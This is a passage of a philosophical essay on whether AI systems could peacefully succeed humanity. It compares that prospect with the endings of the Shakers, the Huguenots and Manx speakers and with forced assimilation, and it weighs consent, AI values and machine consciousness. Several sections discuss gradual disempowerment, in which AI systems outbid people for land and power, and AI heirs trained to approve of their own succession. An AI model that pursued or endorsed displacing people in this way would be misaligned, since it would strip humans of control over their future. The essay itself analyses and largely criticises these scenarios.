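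Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, notes that a last generation might suffer repeated and profound grief as its members died, while also watching many of its projects fail. Old people who outlive their friends can usually still watch younger people grow up. Artificial progeny might give the last humans something similar if the machines could love and be loved, as Shiller assumes. If he is right, a dying woman with a machine at her bedside could have her child with her, but if the machine feels nothing, she might be comfortable and well nursed but alone.

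If an elderly Shaker's carers neglected her, a neighbour could notice and call the police, and a court could appoint someone else. The last humans might rely on machines for their care, policing and courts, with nobody else to turn to. As they became fewer and frailer, they would be less able to repair the machines or check their work. Several independent AI systems could monitor one another, which would help if they did not all fail in the same way. Even then, the last people would have to trust the machines far more than any dwindling sect has had to trust its neighbours.

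Good care also does not answer Scheffler's main point, since he imagines robots providing it and still expects people to despair. To answer him, Shiller would have to show that artificial progeny could be successors as well as carers, so that people would find it worthwhile to write books and start projects for them.

Shiller has his own reason to want that answer, because his principle asks people to benefit future generations only where the sacrifice is comparatively small. If most people spent their last decades feeling that little was worth doing, the sacrifice would be large, however comfortable they were. Timmerman's arguments suggest that people might not feel that way, at least while there were still plenty of others to help. But nobody has lived through such an ending, so Shiller cannot simply assume that the last generation's sacrifice would be small.

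## Consent, refusal and the chance to start again

Even a comfortable last generation might include people who never agreed to be the last. When a small group ends, the rest of humanity offers some protection against this. Members who change their minds can leave, outsiders need not follow the group's example, and if the ending was a mistake, someone can sometimes repair part of the damage.

### Leaving and staying out

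A Shaker who fell in love could leave the village and marry. The Shakers also raised orphans and converts' children, who decided as young adults whether to join, and most of them left.

Because members can leave, staying is good evidence of consent. Sister June Carpenter could have gone back to library work elsewhere, so her decades at Sabbathday Lake suggest she wanted to be there. If people stay because they have nowhere else to go, we learn much less about what they want. Nobody can leave humanity, so a person who objected to peaceful succession would have to refuse to take part and raise children in a world that was closing its schools.

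A person can consent to giving up some control over their life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, points out that children defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to live under another person's authority. Deference is a problem when it distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own. By that test, a Shaker could obey the elders all her life without losing power over it, as long as she understood what she was giving up.

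Shaker vows applied only to the people who took them. The Shakers did not need the agreement of their neighbours in Maine, who had children as usual. Peaceful succession would need the cooperation of everyone able to have children, including people born after the decline had begun. If it took five generations, the first would choose it while the world was still full of people, and the fifth could still refuse but would have fewer possible partners, fewer doctors and fewer playmates for their children.

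### Manx after its last native speaker

The revival of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, shows how much of a loss people can repair. Most islanders spoke Manx in 1800. *Securing the Future of Manx Gaelic* reports that the census counted 4,419 speakers in 1901 and 165 in 1961. Ned Maddrell, the last traditional native speaker, died in 1974. Many academics then declared the language extinct, and the 1981 census did not ask about it.

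But enthusiasts had already learned Manx from Maddrell and other elderly speakers. History Today's *A Very Brief History of the Manx Language* recounts that Éamon de Valera, the Irish prime minister, sent equipment in 1948 to record these speakers. Learners also had an eighteenth-century Manx translation of the Bible. A primary school that teaches in Manx opened in 2001, and in the 2021 census 2,223 people, or 2.6 per cent of the population, reported some ability in the language.

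The revival has not restored a community that speaks Manx from birth. Most speakers learned it at school or as adults, and English is usually their stronger language. Few families raise their children in Manx. Around 2015, a researcher estimated that there were only about a hundred highly fluent speakers. Some young speakers now plan to leave the island because pay is low and housing is expensive.

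The language has changed too. In traditional Manx, speakers stressed "he" with a longer word, *eshyn* instead of *eh*. Some speakers today use the short word and say it more forcefully, as in English. *Er-ash* could once mean "coming to light after being lost", but many speakers now know it only as "back". From the 1930s to the 2000s, reference books repeated a mistaken rule about the word for "towards", and after 1974 learners had no native speaker to ask about it.

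Revivalists have made some of the changes on purpose. Native speakers borrowed freely from English, but some revivalists prefer new Gaelic words, such as *corran buigh* ("yellow crescent") for a banana. Others want to stay closer to the speech of native speakers like Maddrell. The two groups can argue about this because they are alive to use the language.

After the end of humanity, machines might have far better recordings than anyone made of Maddrell, and might speak flawless Manx themselves. But the revival of Manx also needed people who wanted to learn it. Perhaps machines could start humanity again from frozen embryos, if someone had developed artificial wombs. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would then be temporary, so it would not count as terminal extinction. But the machines would decide whether to do this, and the first children would have no human adults to bring them up.

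Without such technology, humanity would have a deadline for changing course. Suppose births held steady until they stopped, and women could have children between the ages of 15 and 45. The number of women of that age would stay the same for fifteen years. It would fall to half after thirty years, a sixth after forty and zero after forty-five, when many people would still have decades to live. The Shakers have no such deadline, since they can accept a convert as long as one of them is alive.

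### Assimilation by force

People can also be too quick to call a group's ending peaceful. Between 1819 and 1969, the US government ran or supported boarding schools that separated Native American, Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian children from their families to assimilate them. In the *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report*, written for the Department of the Interior, Newland (2024) identified 417 of these schools.

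Newland describes what happened to the Hopi when they resisted. In December 1890, soldiers took 104 children from their families and sent them to a boarding school. Four years later, two cavalry companies with rapid-fire guns came to arrest nineteen Hopi leaders who had refused to send more children. The government imprisoned the men on Alcatraz Island until September 1895.

Congress had presented the policy as a rescue. One stated purpose of the Civilization Fund Act of 1819, which laid the groundwork for the schools, was to prevent the "further decline and final extinction of the Indian tribes". Dana Hedgpeth, a Washington Post reporter who investigated the schools, told Brangham and Hudgins in *Investigation reveals higher death toll at Native American boarding schools* that the government later thought it would cost less to "educate" the children than to fight their people.

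The policy did great harm but failed to end the tribes. If it had succeeded, population statistics might have looked much like those for the Huguenots, with fewer speakers of the old language and more marriages to outsiders in each generation. Such figures show that a group is merging into its neighbours, but they do not show whether its members had a choice.

Anyone who cites an assimilated group as a precedent needs evidence about what would have happened to members who refused to assimilate. The Huguenots in Prussia meet this standard fairly well, because they could keep their own churches and many left those churches against their leaders' wishes.

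### Records kept by the people who remain

The deaths at the boarding schools show how official records can make forced assimilation look gentler than it was. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) reported that at least 973 children died at the schools, after staff and contractors had reviewed about 103 million pages of federal records. Later that year, the Washington Post counted 3,104 deaths, according to MPR News' *Washington Post reporter explains how they uncovered more Native children deaths* (2024).

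The lower figure does not mean that the department's investigators were dishonest, since Newland states plainly that the true number is higher. His team used federal records and counted only students who may have died while enrolled at one of the 417 schools. This leaves out children who fell ill at school, withdrew and died at home, as well as deaths at another 1,025 institutions that did not meet the criteria. The Post added material that researchers around the country had collected.

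Some of those who corrected the record belonged to the peoples the schools had tried to assimilate. Deb Haaland, the first Native American cabinet secretary, ordered the government's investigation. Hedgpeth, a member of the Haliwa-Saponi Tribe, travelled with nineteen people from the Fort Belknap Reservation in Montana who brought home the remains of Almeda Heavy Hair, a girl who had gone to the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania in 1890. If assimilation had been complete, fewer people would have had a reason to look for her.

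This biases the precedents. Suppose that 100 groups have ended, 30 gently and 70 by force, and that outsiders kept all the records. They describe the gentle endings accurately but make three in ten of the forced endings look gentle. The records would then contain 51 apparently gentle endings, of which 21, or 41 per cent, were forced. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a group leaves nobody to contradict the outsiders' account.

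This problem is smaller for the Shakers, who have written a great deal about themselves and can still speak to reporters. It would be serious for peaceful succession. AI systems might keep more honest records than governments have, but no human would be left to check their account of how humanity ended.

### Asking everyone to stop

Some people want humanity to end by choice. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American environmentalist Les Knight founded in 1991, asks people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". It opposes killing and compulsion, and it hopes to leave the planet to other species, not to machines.

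The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion out of concern for people. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argued that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On his view, never existing therefore avoids all the pain of a life without depriving anyone of its pleasures.

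Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, also defend voluntary extinction, but they call the appeal to an asymmetry of good and bad "incomprehensible". They argue instead that human life has no higher purpose, and that having children gives it meaning only because adults teach this to children too young to form their own ideas. In their view, parents who do so manipulate their children and corrupt themselves. Häyry and Sukenick offer this conclusion to people who share their premises, without claiming to have proved it to everyone.

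If they are right, the wish for children is less free than it looks, and a refusal to take part in humanity's end might deserve less respect. But a generation that grew up hearing that AI systems were humanity's worthy successors would also have absorbed that idea before it could judge it. All children learn values from somebody, so an upbringing that favours parenthood cannot by itself discredit an adult's wish for a family. It would be different if the people who raised the child had hidden the alternatives or punished anyone who chose them.

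All these defenders hope to persuade people not to have children, but only those they fail to persuade raise the next generation.

### What a small minority could do

The Amish show how much difference this can make. Like the Shakers, they are Protestants who live plainly and somewhat apart from American society, but they marry and have large families. UnHerd's *What the Amish and the Shakers can teach us about demographics* (2018) puts their number at roughly 5,000 in 1920. By June 2026 there were about 421,200 in North America, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), while only a handful of Shakers remained.

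Very few outsiders have joined the Amish. Their families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. Elizabethtown College puts the population's doubling time at about 20 years. Growth may be slowing a little. At the rate since 2017, the population would double in about 22 years, and at the past year's rate it would take 28, though single-year estimates are rough.

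Young Amish people decide for themselves whether to be baptised, often after a period of greater freedom called rumspringa. Häyry and Sukenick might reply that sixteen or more years of Amish upbringing largely determines their choice. Amish schooling also usually stops at about fourteen, which makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere. The high retention rate is therefore weaker evidence of free choice than it first appears, but it shows that a minority can resist the habits of a much larger society for a century.

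Suppose that 99.9 per cent of the world's eight billion people had no more children. The remaining 0.1 per cent, or eight million people, kept having them and grew by 1 per cent a year. They would number eight billion again after t years, where

8 million × 1.01ᵗ = 8 billion

so t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 694 years. After 110 years, when nearly all of the childless majority had died, there would be about 24 million people. Humanity would have become much smaller but would be nowhere near its end.

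The result does not depend on there being many people who refuse:

| People who keep having children | Years to reach eight billion at 0.5% growth | At 1% growth | At 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1,385 | 694 | 234 |
| 800,000 | 1,847 | 926 | 312 |
| 8,000 | 2,770 | 1,388 | 467 |

Reducing the starting number from eight million to 8,000 only doubles the time humanity takes to recover. Sidgwick expected the ordinary wish to marry to keep celibacy from spreading, but in this example humanity recovers even though nearly everyone has given up having children.

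The calculation assumes that the minority's children carry on in the same way. If each couple raises c children and a share s of them stay and have families of their own, each generation is cs/2 times the size of the last. Growth of 1 per cent a year over a 28-year generation requires cs/2 to be about 1.32. If couples had five children, the minority could lose nearly half of them to the childless majority and still grow that fast; if couples had three, it would have to keep 88 per cent. Once the majority had died out, there would be no childless society to join, but over seven centuries descendants could well decide to have smaller families.

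The minority would also need land, energy, medicine and safety from disasters. The Amish get help from the people around them, who sell them farmland, treat them in hospitals and buy what they make. Eight million people could probably keep many of these services going, but 8,000 scattered around the world would struggle even to find partners. By the end of the seven centuries, the minority would need resources for eight billion people, and AI systems might be using those resources.

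A wholly voluntary end of humanity is possible in principle, but almost everyone would have to agree to it, and their descendants would have to keep agreeing. This is awkward for Shiller, who allows that a few human communities could remain for the sake of diversity. If their members were free to have as many children as they liked, their numbers might grow. Shiller would have to either allow that growth, which would somewhat disadvantage the artificial population, or accept limits on their births.

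### Crowding people out

AI systems might be able to prevent that growth without forcing anyone to do anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of US national income, and most people can buy food and housing because somebody wants their work.

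If AI systems can do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers will lose business to those that don't. Wages will then stop being most people's main source of income. In the milder version, people live well on investments or government payments while AI systems control a growing share of the economy. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

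Shiller claims that artificial lives would use resources more efficiently than human lives. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such efficiency would create economic pressure to move resources away from human uses. The same efficiency that is supposed to make replacement a good choice could therefore lead to replacement even if nobody chose it.

An Amish couple might be able to afford $20,000 a year to rent a farm. If a company offers the owner $100,000 to cover the same land with solar panels for its AI systems, and the owner accepts, the couple loses the chance to farm there even though nobody has threatened them. Families who own their farms can refuse to sell, but if they have five children, most of those children will need land from somebody else, so a community can keep the land it has and still be unable to grow.

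Opting out could become harder in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may eventually be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, just as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Governments might not help much, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

None of this is certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters could also act early, for example by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income or by reserving land for human use. But these protections would have to last, and American history suggests they might not. The United States ratified about 374 treaties with Native American tribes, yet Hedgpeth says Native Americans lost more than a billion acres during the boarding-school era.

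If people dwindled because they could not afford to raise families, it would be misleading to say that they had consented. Each landowner would have agreed to a sale, but nobody would have agreed to the combined result. Families priced out of a city can usually move somewhere cheaper, but people could not do that if AI systems outbid them everywhere.

But cost can't invalidate every choice. Many couples today have fewer children than they would like because housing is expensive, and few people would say they were forced to. If that were enough to make low fertility involuntary, the decline of the Parsis would not be clearly voluntary either. Whether cost invalidates a choice depends partly on how high the cost is, but also on whether people can still change the conditions they live under.

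*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test to separate ordinary delegation from permanent disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever getting it back, so depending on AI or handing it control for a while is not enough. By this standard, a generation that chose small families but kept its land, savings and political power would have left its grandchildren free to choose differently, while one that sold its land to companies that would never sell it back would not.

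Even well-informed consent can limit later choices. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap" in which people who agree to let an AI system use their personal data lose some control over how it is used later. The paper is about individuals, who at least lose freedom through their own decisions. In a decline over several generations, most of the people who agreed would be dead by the time their descendants discovered that they could not reverse it.

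### What people say they want

Recent American polls give successionists little reason to expect unanimous agreement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

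These results measure fear of AI, not opposition to peaceful succession. Someone might dread a violent takeover but accept a slow decline in births, or think extinction by AI unlikely but still find it appalling. A better poll would describe a future in which nobody died early, AI systems flourished and no more human children were born, then ask people whether that was acceptable and whether they would go along with it themselves.

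A survey by Blue Rose Research comes somewhat closer, because it asked just over 2,000 Americans about possible futures with AI. Teslo (2026) concludes from it in *Building an unpopular world* that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. She also describes an interview with Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said people should be angry with him and other AI developers, but added that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them. Teslo thinks his remark could reflect indifference, or simply come from working among a small group of like-minded people.

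The Shakers lived among like-minded people, but their choice did not commit anyone else to childlessness. Even if 99 per cent of the world said they were content to be the last generation, 80 million people would not have agreed, and humanity could not end voluntarily without their consent.

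## Whether AI systems could count as humanity's heirs

A successionist can agree that the Shakers and the Huguenots needed other people around them, but still argue that humanity's end would be no different because AI systems would be the surviving population. They would outlive the last human, know who she was, and continue humanity's science and art. If so, the disanalogy argument fails, because it assumes that AI systems could not do for humanity what neighbours did for those groups.

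### From mind children to language models

The idea owes most to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not regard this as oblivion. His essay *The Universal Robot* (1991) explains why he called the machines progeny. It says that humans pass on a biological inheritance through DNA and a cultural one through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. Culture has always needed living people to maintain it, but robots as capable as people, which Moravec called "the children of our minds", could do so alone.

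He also thought that culture was already by far the larger part of us, measured by information. This is plausible, since the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, which comes to less than 800 megabytes, and a small digital library holds more. But the amount of information in something is a poor guide to its importance.

Language models have made Moravec's picture more literal, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing. In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suggest that even a superintelligent AI that destroyed humanity would incorporate much of what people had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, compares AI systems to children, whom parents guide and teach until "they grow into their own beings".

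The phrase "mind children" is still used, though not always for separate machines. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his dinner guests on being part of the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically. He expected people to upload their own minds instead.

Some utilitarians also argue that an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity could continue it by building, discovering and perhaps enjoying things. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century, and people don't usually call it a catastrophe that others will then run the world. If it is acceptable for one generation to replace another, a successionist can ask why it matters so much that the successors be human.

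Children count as their parents' heirs partly because ordinary generations overlap and resemble one another. Children spend years with their parents, have the same kind of body, and end up caring about many of the same things. Calling AI systems our children doesn't settle whether they would be as close to us.

Calling AI systems humanity's "children" also leaves out its human children. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their own children to inherit the future. He also suspects that successionism spreads partly because it lets people who build AI feel like heroes. A correct idea could spread for the same reason, so the point about inheritance is the better objection. Parents with two children do not normally leave everything to one of them, let alone decide that the other should never be born.

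### Where the systems come from and what they know

Being made by people is not enough to make AI systems humanity's heirs, though it gives them a connection with humanity that visiting aliens would lack. People also made nuclear waste, which will last a very long time, and nobody thinks of it as an heir. The survivors of past group endings did not have this connection to the groups that ended. The Shakers did not create the people of Maine, nor did the Huguenots create the Prussians. If those neighbours could carry on after a group that had not created them, then their origin is not what made them suitable.

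AI systems have a much better claim to be heirs of human knowledge. A language model can learn from more text than anyone could read in hundreds of lifetimes, including much that no living person remembers. In this respect, the last human generation could leave its work to better heirs than the Shakers can. Writing leaves out much of what people know only by doing, but recordings and robots with hands could help AI systems learn more of it.

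Knowing what people cared about is different from caring about it, though, so much depends on what the machines would value.

### The values that language models express

A Huguenot in Berlin could count on other people who already cared about Reformed worship. Whether the last humans could count on AI systems in the same way is partly a factual question, and researchers have begun to compare the values expressed in models' outputs with people's values.

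*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had supplied 51,776 judgements, each with a verdict and a reason. The researchers reworded the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise posts from their training data, then put each one to ten models as many times as people had answered it.

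The best single models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average. For example, a model might call something acceptable 85 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of people did. The models did well when people nearly agreed. In the most divisive dilemmas, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points, because a model would often settle on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

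The researchers also sorted the reasons into 60 values. Nine of the ten commonest values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them much more heavily:

| Value | Share of the models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Each side's ten commonest values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

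Nearly two thirds of the values people mentioned were outside their top ten, compared with less than a fifth of those the models mentioned.

The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgements on average, and asking one model 32 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 32 people. Most individuals have favourite reasons too. But when Russo and colleagues pooled the answers from all the models, the average gap in verdicts only fell from 25 points to 22. Prompting models with sets of values that people had used for similar topics helped more. It improved the match with people by 64 per cent, although the diversity of values rose by only 13 per cent. The models can evidently use a wider range of human values than they do by default.

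A much larger study looked at values in general instead of particular dilemmas. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored everyone on ten values, such as tradition, security, power and benevolence, and measured how far each model was from the human average:

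distance = √[(difference on value 1)² + … + (difference on value 10)²]

The benchmark for people was 0.527. Models the study classes as closed-source averaged 0.984, and open-source ones averaged 0.752. One small Hunyuan model scored 0.410, which is closer to the average than the human benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.505. Most of the closed-source models were closest to the rarest of five human types, which accounts for about a tenth of people and puts unusual weight on excitement, power and independence.

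Eleven of 21 representative models also gave less varied answers than the people of any one country. This comparison has the same weakness as the Reddit one, since it sets a single system against millions of people. The lack of variety matters more if a handful of similar models would inherit everything.

These measurements are fragile. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) discusses research in which rewording a question changed models' answers significantly. It also describes a study that compared ten models with people in 20 countries and placed the models in the cultural middle ground, closest to the United States. Zhang and colleagues place most of the models they tested at the edge of human values or beyond it. The two studies used different questionnaires and different models, so the disagreement may not be real, but it would still be rash to say exactly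 where AI values lie.

Zhang and colleagues found that describing a stressful situation in the prompt could easily shift how much a model valued power, excitement or pleasure, but had little effect on benevolence or on concern for everyone's welfare. This should reassure a successionist, since those two are probably the values that a last generation would most want its heirs to keep. However, both studies record models' answers to questions, and these may not match how the models behave, just as plenty of people who praise honesty in a survey are less honest at work.

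The people who outlived past human groups did not need to share all the values of those groups, because they were numerous and held many different views. Whatever a Shaker cared about, someone else probably cared about too. AI systems that all favoured the same ten values could be kind and honest and still leave many human concerns with no one to pursue them.

### Recognition and care

An heir can also be someone who cares about the person who died. Chris Moore, for example, presumably performs Shaker songs partly out of affection for the Shakers.

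Moravec said in a 1995 interview with Wired that robots "are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are", according to an archive of predictions at Elon University. In a 1991 essay, he had made the more modest claim that humanity's biological heritage would be safe "in libraries at least", though its importance would be greatly diminished.

Moravec gave a fuller account in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Robot-run companies would support humanity in a long and comfortable retirement, because human voters would tax them and designers would have built the law into their software. Some of these companies would move into space, lose touch with their human customers, and redesign themselves until the built-in laws no longer mattered much. Moravec expected most of them to stay decent anyway, since immortal beings with excellent memories would want a good reputation.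 But he also thought that any being that fell behind its neighbours in space was likely to be eaten, and that this might happen routinely to people who left Earth too late.

A good reputation is useful mainly with those who may have something to offer later. The last few thousand humans, all of them old, would have very little to offer, so they would need machines that cared about them for their own sake.

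Designers might be able to build machines that feel affection for people. Moravec wrote that a robot could be "constructed to enjoy the role" of serving people, and pointed out that evolution had produced self-sacrificing mothers. Since natural selection shaped a mother's love, it would be odd to dismiss a machine's affection just because somebody designed it. But this defence works only if the machine feels affection and doesn't just behave as if it did.

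People would also have to recognise the machines as their heirs. A woman who leaves her house to a niece usually knows her, and people who grew up with AI companions might come to love some of them much as she loves her niece. The last generation might then see the machines as family, but nobody can promise this on its behalf.

### Artificial successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors but do not recommend that humanity make way for them. They think human beings have great intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent extinction. Their proposal concerns a case in which runaway climate change or an incurable virus is slowly making the Earth uninhabitable and there is no time to stop it. They argue that people should then try to save part of what would be lost by building humanoid robots that could survive where people could not.

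Some of the robots would copy particular individuals, an idea Lavazza and Vilaça take from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her sick daughter. Each of these robots would absorb a person's memories as stories, images and sounds, and learn that person's character from their past behaviour. Other robots would start from average human psychology instead.

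Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious, or at least not in the way that people are. But they think the robots could still preserve some value by behaving well towards one another and advancing knowledge. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and steer its evolution towards beings like us, so that the Earth could eventually recover what it had lost.

Somebody would have to decide which human traits the robots should have and which people they should copy. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world could agree on this in time, and suggest giving the decision to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic vote. The algorithm would search for the traits most likely to help the robots flourish. This would not settle the disagreement, because engineers would still have to choose the training data and define flourishing, and cultures and religions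 differ on those questions.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler worries that the plan accepts extinction too soon, when the money and effort could go towards preventing it. He makes this point most sharply about extinction caused by AI. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of artificial successors might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with them. Erler answers that such a network should also be able to stop the superintelligence from killing everyone, in which case humanity would not need successors.

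Erler accepts that a fallback is reasonable, since nobody can be sure of preventing every catastrophe. But he doubts that successors without conscious experience would be worth much. Suppose you could live for many extra years, but only in a state like sleepwalking. You might write a great novel or become a superb pianist, but you would never be aware of it, and nobody else would consciously read or hear your work. Erler thinks few people would want those years. He has similar doubts about a world full of systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, which would make ever greater advances in science and culture with no conscious being to notice them.

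Someone who thinks achievement or knowledge is good in itself may still see some value in that world. Erler allows for this and concludes only that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

Even if Lavazza and Vilaça's argument succeeded completely, it would do little to support peaceful succession. People on a sinking ship have good reason to put their letters in a bottle, but that is no reason to sink the ship. The argument would show that AI heirs are better than no heirs, while a successionist has to show that it is acceptable to choose them when humanity could continue.

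### Doubt about whether anyone would be there

When the last Shaker dies, nobody will doubt that the people of Maine have feelings. Nobody doubted it of the Prussians who took on Huguenot apprentices' trades, or of the islanders who learned Manx. They had the same kind of brain as the people they outlived and were born in the same way. People could argue about whether the survivors were kind or wise, but not about whether they were conscious. We therefore can't use past endings of human groups to judge an ending whose survivors might not be conscious.

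What AI systems say about themselves is weak evidence of whether they have an inner life. The philosopher Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner devised a test that looks at whether a machine thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, and at how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça say that advanced language models could easily pass this test unless their training prevented it. Human writing is full of souls, ghosts and out-of-body experiences, so a model can learn to talk about them whether or not it has an inner life. AI systems look like heirs because they know so much about humanity, but that knowledge also makes their descriptions of their own experience harder to trust.

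The doubt changes the arithmetic of replacement. On the earlier sum, giving machines r units of resources changes total happiness by r(m − h), where m and h are what machines and people get from each unit. Now suppose there is only a probability p that the machines are conscious, and that they get no happiness at all if they are not. The expected change becomes

r(pm − h)

which is a gain only if p is greater than h/m. If machines would be four times as good as people at turning resources into happiness, p has to be more than a quarter.

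At p = 0.5, replacement would then have a positive expected value, but also a 50% chance of ending all the happiness those resources had supported. Many people would refuse that gamble even if they accepted the calculation. The formula also assumes that conscious machines would be happy. If they might suffer instead, m could be negative.

A utilitarian who takes the gamble seriously has a strong reason to wait. On Parfit's figure of a billion habitable years, a delay of a thousand years would use up a millionth of the time, and people might learn a great deal about consciousness in the meantime. A successionist could reply that the question may never have a certain answer and people can't wait forever. That is fair, but it supports waiting until research stops making progress, which plainly hasn't happened yet.

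Shiller avoids the problem by assuming that people will be able to build conscious minds. This is a legitimate condition to place on his argument, but someone who accepts every step of the argument could still be right to oppose any replacement people can actually carry out.

### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery would object to machines replacing humanity even if they were certainly conscious, and wiser and happier than people. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that applied only to biological humans, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not want her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter and kinder people could take their place. She expects most people to feel the same way, and thinks they can act together on that preference without proving that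 it is objectively right.

She makes an exception for cases where extinction is almost unavoidable. She thinks it would then be worth trying to build a good successor, which is close to Lavazza and Vilaça's view.

Shiller would call her preference a bias. An attachment is not justified just because it comes naturally, since people inherit many impulses that they are right to resist, including the urge to hurt their rivals. Many people also once thought it natural to prefer their own race.

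The comparison with racism is strongest once conscious AI systems exist, because it would then be hard to defend mistreating them for not being human. But a decision not to create them, or to create fewer, does not mistreat anybody. A couple who have a child of their own instead of adopting may be showing a preference for kin, and few people would call them bigots, even though there are real children who need homes. Machines that have not been built have no such needs. Shiller's argument does not require a victim, since it is about choosing the better of two futures, but the charge of bias is much weaker without one.

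Another reply is that distant human descendants are no closer to us than AI systems would be. People in the year 12000 may have bodies, languages and morals we would find baffling, and some successionists say they feel no more attachment to them than to a civilisation of machines. There is some genetic support for this reply, since distant descendants often carry none of a given ancestor's DNA.

However, this reply is about the wrong people. If births stopped within a few generations, the first people missing would be somebody's grandchildren, not strangers in the year 12000. Later generations would be further away, but each would have parents who loved them, and someone can care about that whole chain without feeling anything in particular for the people at the far end.

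Panickssery's objection has a more awkward consequence for critics of succession. Many Parsis prefer their own kind too, and would be very sorry if the Parsis died out. Most outsiders sympathise but do not think anyone acts wrongly when a Parsi marries out or has no children. If a preference for one's own people does not make the end of the Parsis wrong, a preference for one's own species does not obviously make the end of humanity wrong. This preference gives those who have it a good reason to keep having children and to object if others try to stop them, but it does not give the same reason to someone who would be happy to see machines take over.

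### Heirs made by the people who are ending

The neighbours of the Shakers and the Huguenots existed independently of them, with their own farms, churches and opinions. AI heirs would exist only because humans had made them, and this affects more than how closely they would resemble humans.

The fact that the proposed AI heirs do not yet exist affects the argument about resources. When a village empties, the people nearby may already need the land, but machines need no resources until somebody builds them. Shiller asks people to give up their place to beings who could use it better, but people would first have to decide to create those beings. They could instead build fewer machines, or machines that do not compete with people.

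A company could train its AI systems to approve of succeeding humanity, and their approval would then be no evidence that the handover was right. The Prussians, by contrast, could form their own view of the Huguenots, and not all of them were welcoming. English law generally prevents people who witness a will from inheriting under it, but AI systems would be both the heirs and the only witnesses left.

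Parents make their children too, as Moravec and Sutton would point out, and children grow up believing much of what their parents taught them. But parents have never been able to specify what their children will enjoy, and billions of parents have raised the human population, whereas a small number of companies make the leading AI systems and keep revising them. Zhang and colleagues found that successive versions of the same model expressed measurably different values.

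AI companies are only a tiny part of the humanity that would end. A childless Shaker who leaves her savings to a friend is giving away her own property, but an AI company that makes humanity's heirs would be choosing them for eight billion other people, most of whom want their own relatives to be their heirs.

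## How the comparison changes with the form of AI succession

AI systems could take humanity's place while many people were still alive. People might live under AI government, which both its supporters and its critics call a handover. A few small human communities might remain among a much larger AI population. Humans might gradually change themselves into something else. Or births might fall to zero while AI systems multiplied, in which case peaceful succession would end in terminal extinction.

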